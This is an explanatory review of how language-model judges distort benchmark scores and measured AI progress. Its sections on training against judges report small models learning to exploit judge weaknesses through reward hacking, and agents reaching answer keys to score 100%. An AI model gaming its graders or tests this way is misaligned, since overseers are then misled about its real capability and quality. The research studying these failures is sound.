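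The limit held on real data. On MMLU, with GPT-4, Claude Sonnet and Llama 3 70B as judges, the best possible multiplier stayed below two except when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. It was often well below two, even when the judge was somewhat stronger than the candidate. On MT-Bench, GPT-4's multiplier approached two for some of the six candidates but never reached it. Using the probabilities that Llama 3.1 405B gave each answer, instead of its single choice, raised the multiplier on MMLU, but not above two when it judged the stronger Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

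### When the limit doesn't apply

The limit applies only when the judge makes at least as many mistakes as the candidate. If the judge makes only a fraction $\epsilon$ as many, the limit rises to $2/\epsilon$, so a judge with a quarter of the candidate's error rate could make each human label worth up to eight labels used without the judge.

That can happen when checking is much easier than doing the task. On MKA's professional tasks, GPT-6 Luna differed from the experts on 3.8% of verdicts, while the best candidate missed 27% of the weighted criteria. If the judge's $p$ and $q$ were both 96.2%, each human label would be worth between five and six. This estimate is rough because it treats the criteria as separate questions of equal weight, but it is far above two. The same applies to cheap, weak models graded by a strong one, and to tasks with enough data to train a specialised judge.

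Sampling by subject helps less. A judge that is weaker overall than the model it scores might still be stronger in certain subjects, so experts could estimate each subject separately. Dorner and colleagues tried this with the 57 subjects in MMLU. The multiplier stayed below two in every subject when GPT-4 judged two stronger models, and it exceeded two in only six subjects when Claude, a stronger model than GPT-4, judged GPT-4.

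The proof also covers only unbiased methods. It does not cover the inversion with known error rates, because that method assumes that information from other models applies to the new one. If it doesn't, the method is biased. Another method assumes less about the judge.

### Bounding the judge's error rates

With few human labels, estimates of the judge's error rates, $p$ and $q$, can be far from the truth. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) limits this problem by restricting each error rate to a plausible range. Its method then finds the true score, $p$ and $q$ that together best explain both the human labels and the judge's verdicts.

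The ranges come from the labelled answers. If the judge accepts 162 of 180 right answers, the range for $p$ is about 87% to 92%. If it rejects 16 of 20 wrong ones, the range for $q$ is about 67% to 87%, which is wider because it is based on fewer answers. These are 75% intervals, so the true rate will sometimes fall outside them.

A range that excludes the true value biases the score, and a very wide range has no effect. Shen and colleagues show that, in a simplified version of the method with fixed rates, this bias remains however much data the maintainers collect. The gain in precision shrinks as the number of labels grows, so the method suits small samples. For a candidate that gets 90% of answers right, a small error in $p$ biases the score nine times as much as an equal error in $q$, because the candidate has nine times as many right answers as wrong ones.

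On toxic comments and on unsafe chatbot answers, the method reduced the mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with prediction-powered inference, roughly equivalent to having 220 labels instead of 200. A version that estimated the error rates separately for answers on which the judge was more or less confident reduced it by up to about 30%. But the judges in the main tests were much larger than the models they judged. In one test, Llama 3.3 70B judged Alpaca 7B. The results therefore give little evidence that the method would greatly reduce the number of labels needed when the judge is the weaker model.

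### What a panel of judges removes

A panel replaces one judge's verdict with the majority or average verdict of several. This reduces random variation between runs and the effect of quirks that only one judge has. Suppose a panel has one judge from each of four families, and each adds 7 points to its own family's win rates. The panel's average adds about 1.75 points to each of the four, so the bias cancels when they are compared with each other. A developer with no judge on the panel would still be at a disadvantage. Vossler and colleagues avoid this by not letting a judge grade its own family.

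If $K$ judges each have an error rate $e$, and $\bar\rho$ is the average correlation between two judges' errors, the variance of their average error is

$$\frac{e(1-e)}{K}\left[1+(K-1)\bar\rho\right]$$

Independent judges have $\bar\rho = 0$, so nine of them reduce the variance to a ninth. If $\bar\rho$ is above zero, the panel is equivalent to only

$$K_{\text{eff}}=\frac{K}{1+(K-1)\bar\rho}$$

independent judges, and even an endless panel can't exceed $1/\bar\rho$. Three studies measured this correlation. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked models whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, used pairs of answers from RewardBench, where the better answer is known. *SynthAVE* (2026) used its panel to check labels for products in online shops.

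| Panel | Judges | Error correlation | Equivalent independent judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models from seven families (Kohli) | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| Judge configurations (*SynthAVE*) | 21 | 0.36 | 2.6 |
| Five small open models, two prompts each (Hossain and colleagues) | 10 | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5, Grok 4.5 (Hossain and colleagues) | 3 | 0.56 | 1.4 |

All nine of Kohli's judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items. If their errors had been independent, this would have happened on fewer than one. The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single judge was right 71.8% of the time. On two similar datasets, the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points. Weighting the votes by accuracy, or estimating each judge's pattern of errors, closed at most 11% of the gap between this panel and one whose judges made independent errors. People disagree about many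 of the items, so some of the shared errors may be reasonable readings that the human majority rejected.

The three frontier judges in the last row were right 92% of the time on average. If their errors were independent, a majority vote would be right about 98% of the time, but it was right 93.3% of the time. Judges from different developers shared errors about as much as three Gemini models did, so using one judge from each company didn't make their errors independent. *SynthAVE* did find a difference, with errors correlated at 0.53 within families and 0.34 between them, and its panel beat every individual judge.

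Adding five small open models to six frontier judges doubled the equivalent number of independent judges from 1.9 to 3.8, because weak and strong models make different mistakes. But the mixed panel was right only 91.5% of the time, less often than the three frontier judges, because the small models made many more mistakes.

Panels can also make a result look more certain than it is. Hossain and colleagues used ten judges and 100 pairs of answers to compare two ways of testing whether one set of answers was better than another. Treating the 1,000 votes as separate observations gave a significant result in 79% of their samples, compared with 52% when they treated each pair as one observation to allow for errors the judges shared.

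### Small juries, debates and debiasing

Small judges gain little from voting, even when they have reference answers. *SLMJURY* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) tested 16 models with up to 14 billion parameters as judges on mathematics, science and general reasoning. The best single judge, Phi-4, was right 89.55% of the time. The best of all possible three-judge juries drawn from the top five judges was right 89.61% of the time. The difference is within random error, and the jury needs three times as many model runs.

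Letting judges discuss their verdicts lowered accuracy. In debates of up to five rounds, three judges criticised each other's reasoning and could change their verdicts. The best debating team was right 87.04% of the time, 0.77 percentage points below the same model working alone. The best team of different models was 3.29 points below its strongest member. Laddha and colleagues suggest that a confident wrong verdict can lead another judge to abandon a correct one.

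Changes to a single judge's procedure can help more. Soumik's *Judging the Judges*, which shares its main title with the trivia study by Thakur and colleagues, compared nine debiasing strategies on five judges and three benchmarks. Three gains remained significant after correction for the number of tests, two for Claude Sonnet 4 (11.5 and 7.3 points) and one for Gemini 2.5 Flash (7.5 points). Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o gained less, and those gains could be due to chance. The best setup, Gemini 2.5 Flash with a low-cost combination of strategies, reached 71.0% agreement at about $0.001 per verdict.

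No single adjustment would suit all five judges, because three preferred longer answers, Claude Sonnet 4 preferred shorter ones, and GPT-4o was nearly neutral. Formatting affected most judges more than length or position did, usually in favour of headers and lists over plain prose. Debiasing improves the judge, but a judge with 71% agreement can still make large errors in a ranking, so debiasing doesn't replace a check against human labels.

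### Matching the remedy to the fault

| Fault | Suitable remedy | Remaining problem |
|---|---|---|
| Verdicts change from run to run | Repeated runs or a panel | Mistakes that recur every time |
| Known error rates, the same for every candidate | Inverting the formula | More random error in the corrected score |
| Error rates that change with the candidate | Human labels on each candidate's answers | At most a twofold saving if the judge is no more accurate than the candidate |
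| Preference for its own family | Judges from other families | Tastes that the families share |
| Mistakes that most judges share | Exact checks, correct reference answers or human labels | Cost, and tasks with no single right answer |
| Differences that the judge could see but doesn't look for | More specific criteria, as in the tournament that Chen and colleagues tested | No guarantee that the new order is right |

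Scores are hardest to correct for a new frontier model on open-ended work, where no exact check exists and the judge may share the candidate's mistakes. Human labels on that model's own answers are the only remedy in the table that doesn't depend on another model being right. One GDPval comparison takes an expert over an hour, so 200 labels take more than 200 hours for each new model. If the true win rate were 90%, adding a judge that agrees with experts 90% of the time could at best make those 200 labels as precise as 360, saving about 160 hours.

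## Do judge limits make AI progress look slower or faster than it is?

Whether a judge makes progress look slower or faster depends more on how its errors change from one model to the next than on how many errors it makes. If a judge adds seven points to every model's score, the scores are too high, but the differences between models are still correct. A judge that can't distinguish between answers above a certain quality may score last year's models accurately but miss most of this year's gains, making progress look slower than it is.

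Progress looks slower than it is when the measured score rises by less than the true score on the same questions. Suppose a model has a true score of $b$ and its successor has $b'$, while the judge's true positive and true negative rates change from $p$ and $q$ to $p'$ and $q'$. The formula for the measured score then gives

$$\text{measured gain} = (p+q-1)(b'-b) \;-\; b'(p-p') \;+\; (1-b')(q-q')$$

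The first term is the true gain, shrunk by the judge's slope. The second takes points away if the judge recognises fewer of the successor's right answers. The third adds points if the judge accepts more of the successor's wrong ones.

The table applies this to a true gain of 10 points, starting from the judge with $p = 0.9$ and $q = 0.8$.

| True score | Rates unchanged | $p$ falls by 5 points | $q$ falls by 20 points |
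|---|---|---|---|
| 60% to 70% | 7.0 | 3.5 | 13.0 |
| 85% to 95% | 7.0 | 2.3 | 8.0 |

If only $q$ changes, it has to fall by more than 10 points before the gain from 60% to 70% looks too large. For the gain from 85% to 95%, it has to fall by more than 60 points, because the stronger model gives so few wrong answers for the judge to accept. A judge can therefore exaggerate progress fairly easily among models in the middle of a benchmark's scale, but it will nearly always understate progress near the top. On a very hard benchmark, the best models in the world may still be in the middle.

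### Judges that missed the jump to reasoning models

*Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation*, an October 2026 study by LASR Labs and others, provides the most direct evidence that judge limits make AI progress look slower than it is. It tested whether a judge can tell how capable a new model is using questions that have become too easy for scores to separate models.

The researchers sorted models into half-year groups. For each group, they used the previous half-year's models, whose abilities they knew, as references and chose the judge from the three strongest. The judge was therefore older than the models it had to evaluate, as happens when a benchmark ages. They gave it two correct solutions to the same question, and it had to pick the one from the more capable model.

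Comparisons between pairs of reference models showed how strongly the judge's preferences followed real differences in ability. The researchers then used that relationship to turn a new model's wins into an estimate:

$$\hat\theta = \theta_{\text{ref}} + \frac{1}{k}\,\log\frac{\text{wins}}{\text{losses}}$$

Here $\theta_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model's ability and $k$ is the judge's sensitivity. If $k$ is 1 and the new model wins three comparisons out of four, its estimated ability is log 3, or 1.1 units, above the reference model's. The full method adds a small correction for very lopsided results and averages over several references and benchmarks.

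The ability scale comes from item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates the ability of each test-taker and the difficulty of each question together. For a model with ability $\theta$ and a question with difficulty $d$, the chance of a right answer is

$$g + \frac{1-g}{1+e^{-a(\theta-d)}}$$

where $g$ is the chance of guessing correctly and $a$ is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. With $g = 0$ and $a = 1$, a model gets half of the questions at its own level right, 73% of those one unit easier and 95% of those three units easier. Unlike a percentage, the scale has no upper limit. In mathematics, GPT-4 is at −1.85, DeepSeek-V3 (late 2024) at −0.73, the May 2025 version of DeepSeek R1 at 0.76 and Kimi K2 Thinking (late 2025) at 1.64.

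The judges' estimates for mathematics failed in early 2025, when the first reasoning models entered the comparison. The judge was Llama 3.3 70B, from late 2024. Its mean squared error was 0.24 on the three new models that didn't reason at length before answering, but 6.20 on the five reasoning models, for which its estimates were 2.1 to 3.0 units too low. With $g = 0$ and $a = 1$, that is like expecting a model to get half of a set of questions right when it gets 89% to 95% right.

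Assigning all eight models the average ability of the references would have given a slightly lower error than using the judge, 3.41 instead of 3.97. Hiding the reasoning text from the judge roughly halved its error on the reasoning models, to 3.37, though with so few models that drop may be due to chance. In science, the judge for the same half-year still had a lower error than the average did, 0.65 against 1.16.

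### Outgrown or unfamiliar?

If judges fail because candidates surpass them, the judges' errors should increase with the candidate's lead. The same study tested this by measuring each new model's lead over the strongest reference. The judge's error showed no clear relationship with that lead in science, mathematics, coding or cybersecurity.

The error grew with the gap in time between the models being placed and the references and judges used to place them. For science models of early 2026, it was 0.25 with references and judges from the previous half-year, 0.47 with those from early 2025, and 10.39 with those from 2023. But when the researchers asked judges to place older models, the errors were about as large as for newer models at the same distance in time. If the judges' only problem were that they were too weak, they should have placed the older models more accurately.

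This suggests that a candidate's unfamiliarity matters at least as much as its superiority. A fixed judge might therefore track progress tolerably for a while, miss much of the gain when developers change how models work, and keep scoring later models of the new kind too low until someone replaces the judge. The evidence for this pattern is one failure in one subject, and the judges were guessing at ability from correct answers, which is a harder and more unusual task than grading.

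One of the study's examples also shows how a judge can be right for a poor reason. A physics question asks for the two eigenvalues of a matrix, and both models answered correctly. The stronger model, GLM-5.2, added a derivation that wrongly stated that the squares of 1 and −1 sum to 1. The judge preferred this answer in both orders and praised its rigour without mentioning the error. Longer derivations may well be a sign of ability in models that haven't been trained to impress a judge. But a model trained on the judge's preferences can learn to write longer derivations without becoming more capable.

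### An 8-billion-parameter model next to o3

In March 2026, Liu, Yu and colleagues showed in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* how far such training can raise a score. They used reinforcement learning to train Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024. The model tried several answers to each prompt, a judge rated them, and training made the better-rated kinds of answer more likely. They trained one version against a judge that compared pairs of answers and another against a judge that scored answers one at a time. Both judges reasoned before giving a verdict.

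The researchers then ran the trained models on Arena-Hard v2.0 with GPT-4.1 as the judge, which had played no part in the training.

| Model | Creative writing | Hard prompts |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 92.4% | 86.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained against a pairwise judge | 90.8% | 86.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained against a single-answer judge | 89.6% | 39.1% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 89.2% | 48.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 85.2% | 55.9% |
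| GPT-4.1 | 78.6% | 60.6% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 72.5% | 47.9% |

The first of the two trained models ranked second to o3 on both sets of prompts. When Liu and colleagues read the outputs, they found that the models had learned to exploit weaknesses in judges rather than give better answers. These scores already include Arena-Hard's style control, which adjusts for length and formatting but didn't catch the problem.

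The pairwise judge had looked excellent beforehand, making the same choice as gpt-oss-120b, the larger model the study used as its standard, 94.8% of the time on ordinary answers. That figure didn't measure how the judge would respond to answers from a model that had adapted to it over many training steps.

The result doesn't carry over to every model. Two other small models that trained against single-answer judges did not reach comparable scores on Arena-Hard.

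### Why scores outrun quality

*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) writes a judge's score as a sum:

$$\text{judge's score} = \text{true quality} + \text{bias} + \text{noise}$$

Bias is anything other than quality that raises the judge's score, such as length or a confident tone. Training uses only the total score, so it reinforces any change that raises that score, whether through better quality or more bias.

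Suppose that quality and bias vary independently among a model's answers, both follow a bell curve, and noise is negligible. If training picks out the answers with the highest scores, the share of the gain that comes from quality is on average

$$\frac{\operatorname{Var}(\text{quality})}{\operatorname{Var}(\text{quality})+\operatorname{Var}(\text{bias})}$$

At first, the standard deviation may be 1 for answer quality and 0.5 for bias, so 80% of the measured gain is real. As the model approaches the best answers it can write, its answers vary less in quality. If the standard deviation of quality falls to 0.25 while that of bias stays at 0.5, only 20% of any further measured gain is real.

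Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, observed a similar shift. They trained Qwen 2.5 7B on medical and science questions, with GPT-4o mini checking each answer against a list of criteria. Every 25 training steps, they had three stronger judges from different developers recheck the criteria that GPT-4o mini had newly marked as met. The share that all three rejected rose from 39% early in training to 65% in medicine, and from 63% to 75% in science. GPT-4o mini's scores kept climbing while those from the stronger judges levelled off.

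In a typical mistake, the judge gave credit for a two-part criterion when the answer covered only one part. GPT-OSS-120B, a better judge, made the same kinds of mistakes but about a seventh as many. When it supervised the training, the rejected share stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend.

Even judging the criteria accurately didn't guarantee better answers. Strong judges preferred the trained model when Mahmoud and colleagues gave them the list of criteria, but preferred the version from before training when they didn't have the list. The criteria mostly rewarded mentioning things, and the trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate, concise and relevant. These strong judges are language models too, so the results depend on some language models checking the judgments of others.

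In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) avoided that weakness by using grade-school math problems with known answers. Wang trained a half-billion-parameter model against a 3-billion-parameter judge that saw no reference answers. On 200 held-out problems, the share of answers the judge accepted rose from 57% to 91%, while the share that were correct fell from 33% to 25%.

Those four figures limit how well the judge can have performed. At the end, it accepted 91 of every 100 answers, but at most 25 of those were right, so it accepted at least 66 of the 75 wrong answers, or 88%. At the start, it accepted at least 24 of the 67 wrong answers, or 36%. An even larger judge accepted a wrong answer that set out the figures 5, 8 and 28 correctly but added them up to 31 instead of 41.

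Training on exact answers instead of a judge's verdicts raised a 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy by 5.4 points. None of the twelve pairings of model and judge raised average accuracy by more than 4 points. The smaller model showed no clear gain even with exact answers, so the judge wasn't the only obstacle to its improvement.

More accurate judges were fooled less. With a 7-billion-parameter judge, acceptance of the small model's answers rose only from 47% to 58%, while true accuracy stayed at 33%. Wang also tested whether a model takes longer to learn to fool a judge that has a larger lead over it. In one planned comparison, the model learned to fool the judge 3.5 times sooner in the pairing where the judge had the larger lead. With only twelve pairings, Wang couldn't separate the effect of the lead from that of the judge's accuracy.

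### When does training inflate a benchmark?

A judged benchmark exaggerates progress if developers train models to score well with its judge, or with another judge that has similar weaknesses. Repeatedly choosing the version of a model with the best judged score should also exaggerate progress, but less. Scores then rise faster as developers optimise harder, even if quality improves at a constant rate.

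Training against a judge can also bring real gains. *RubricArmor* (2026) generated criteria for 2,000 user queries and trained three models on them, which raised all three models' AlpacaEval 2.0 win rates with GPT-4.1 as the judge. The paper attributes the gains to the models completing the tasks properly, because longer or more heavily formatted answers didn't explain them. This rules out two common biases but not subtler ones, since a language model both supplied the reward and judged the result.

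Tuning a judge on a small sample carries a similar risk. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes developers who adjusted a judge's prompt until it agreed with human labels on 80% of a sample of 15 cases. The same prompt reached 51.9% agreement on the full set of 54 software repositories. Benchmark maintainers who publish the agreement rate from the tuning sample will overstate how well they can measure progress.

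None of these experiments shows how much such training has raised the scores of leading models. The trained models had between half a billion and 32 billion parameters, and the researchers set out to study the failure. The experiments do show that a judged score can rise a long way without the answers getting better, which is a reason to check gains with a measure that works differently.

### Measures that need no judge

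| Measure | What settles the grade | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice and exact-answer exams | An answer key | Wrong keys, and a maximum of 100% |
| Programming tasks | Tests that run the program | Faults that the tests don't cover |
| Proofs in Lean | A proof checker | Covers only what someone can state formally |
| Long software tasks | Automatic checks, with difficulty measured in human working time | Few very long tasks |
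| Arena-Hard, AlpacaEval, HealthBench | A language model | Ceilings, shared mistakes and training against the judge |
| GDPval | Human experts | Cost, and disagreement between experts |

Measures that don't use a judge would have made the small Llama model's success look suspicious. Llama 3.1 8B was at −2.00 on the LASR Labs study's mathematics scale before Liu and colleagues trained it, almost 2.8 units below the May 2025 version of DeepSeek R1. After training, it led DeepSeek R1 by 38 points on Arena-Hard's hard prompts, which are mainly about coding and mathematics. Training on general instructions is very unlikely to have closed the gap in ability, let alone reversed it.

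Agents can still cheat on tests that don't use a judge. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* also reports agents that reached the answer key. Across six test suites, such runs scored 100%, while runs without cheating scored between 35% and 89%. Tests without a judge can also have ceilings. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures *time horizons*, meaning how long a task takes a human expert when a model completes tasks of that length about half the time. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives an estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval is wide because METR's set of tasks was nearly saturated.

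METR has since added tasks that take people far longer. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) conclude in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that capabilities that matter for AI research are growing quickly and becoming harder to measure. METR's original plot showed time horizons doubling every four months. The update found that some capabilities are still improving exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Where a program checks the answers, this trend can't have been held down by judge ceilings or pushed up by training against a judge.

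*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises a METR finding that Anthropic's models have improved about twice as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. The finding uses the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. A language-model judge's errors can affect the index only through the benchmarks that use a judge, and the other benchmarks dilute the effect.

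The 60 benchmarks that Akhtar and colleagues studied, most of them from developers' own reports, give a rough idea of how many benchmarks could depend on a judge. Of these, 28 had fixed answer options, so they needed no judge. Another 31 asked for free text, but that includes programs and short answers that software can check. Judges therefore affect at most about half of this set, and probably much less.

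The best-known evidence that AI is improving quickly mostly doesn't depend on model judges. Evidence about writing, advice and other open-ended work depends on them much more, and the usual alternative is human grading.

Even with a perfect grader, it would be hard to call AI progress "slower" or "faster". In an August 2026 essay, *general capability and capabilities generally have no good y*, Gregory Lewis argues that benchmark scores may show which model is better without showing how much better. A rise from 60% to 70% could be a larger or smaller advance than one from 80% to 90%. Time horizons partly address this problem by using hours of human work as the unit. For other benchmarks, comparing a measured score with the true score can show what the judge adds or removes, but not how much progress a point represents.

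### Is the gap on open-ended work partly a grading effect?

According to Newsroom America, METR's update also found that models are still weaker at tasks requiring judgment than at coding. When exact checks grade the coding and model judges grade the open-ended work, part of a gap like this could come from the grading. This is an inference from the arithmetic, and nobody seems to have measured the effect directly.

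Suppose that true scores on both kinds of task rise from 60% to 90%. An exact check measures a gain of 30 points. With the judge at $p = 0.9$ and $q = 0.8$, the measured score rises from 62% to 83%, a gain of 21 points. If $p$ also falls to 0.8 because the stronger model's right answers are harder to recognise, the final score is 74%, a gain of only 12 points. Progress on open-ended work would then appear less than half as fast as progress on exactly checked tasks, even though the true gains were equal.

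There is good evidence that grading can't explain the whole gap. METR asked models to design new evaluations for AI, and its staff marked the results. According to Newsroom America, the staff considered none of them useful. No model judge was involved, so the work itself was weak, unless the staff's standards were unreasonable.

The results for saturation don't suggest a large grading effect either. If judges strongly compressed scores, benchmarks with free-text answers should be more saturated than those with fixed options, but Akhtar and colleagues found little difference. Their comparison didn't separate the effects of answer format and benchmark age, however, and many of the free-text benchmarks may not use judges.

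In another of METR's tests, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. This supports the grading explanation's assumption that judges are less reliable where no exact check exists. It is also an example of the gap, because grading an argument is open-ended work.

Weak judges may slow actual as well as measured progress on open-ended tasks, which would make the gap with coding and mathematics real. Newsroom America links the rapid gains in coding and mathematics to reinforcement learning, which works best when a program can check each answer. For open-ended tasks, developers often have to use a judge's verdicts as the reward. If those verdicts are poor, the model learns less, as Wang's comparison with exact answers suggests for one small model.

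Training against judges could also hide part of the gap by inflating scores on open-ended work, leaving models further behind there than the benchmarks suggest. To find out which effect is larger, researchers could have a judge grade several generations of models on a checkable benchmark without seeing the answer key. Comparing the judge's scores with those from the key would show how much the judge understates or overstates progress on those questions.

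### Which way each fault pushes

The table shows which way each fault usually distorts the results when nothing else changes. "Trend" compares the measured gain with the gain in the true score, except for the old baseline, where it compares win rates with differences in strength.

| Fault | Level | Trend | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant error rates | Too high for weak models, too low for strong ones | Too slow | Certain as arithmetic, but real error rates often change |
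| More rejected right answers as candidates solve harder questions | Too low for strong models | Too slow | Good for the effect of difficulty; little follow-up over years |
| Mistakes that judge and candidates share | Too high for models weaker than the judge, too low for stronger ones | Too slow, sometimes backwards | A proof for an extreme case, and experiments with exam answers |
| An old, weak baseline model | Win rates can be correct | Too slow near 100% | Strong, from the arithmetic of win rates |
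| Candidates that work in an unfamiliar way | Too low | Too slow when the change comes | One clear failure, in mathematics |
| Wrong or outdated reference answers, as in Omni-MATH | Usually too low for strong models | Too slow near the top | Strong that such errors exist; their share varies by benchmark |
| More convincing wrong answers | Too high | Too fast, mainly in the middle of the scale | Good across models of different strength |
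| Training against a judge | Too high | Too fast while the training continues | Strong for small models; unknown for leading ones |
| Family preference | Too high for the judge's relatives | Nearly right within a family if the preference is constant; otherwise either way | Good for the direction, weak for changes over time |
| A new judge without regrading | Either way | A false jump or drop at the change | Strong, from answers that two judges scored |
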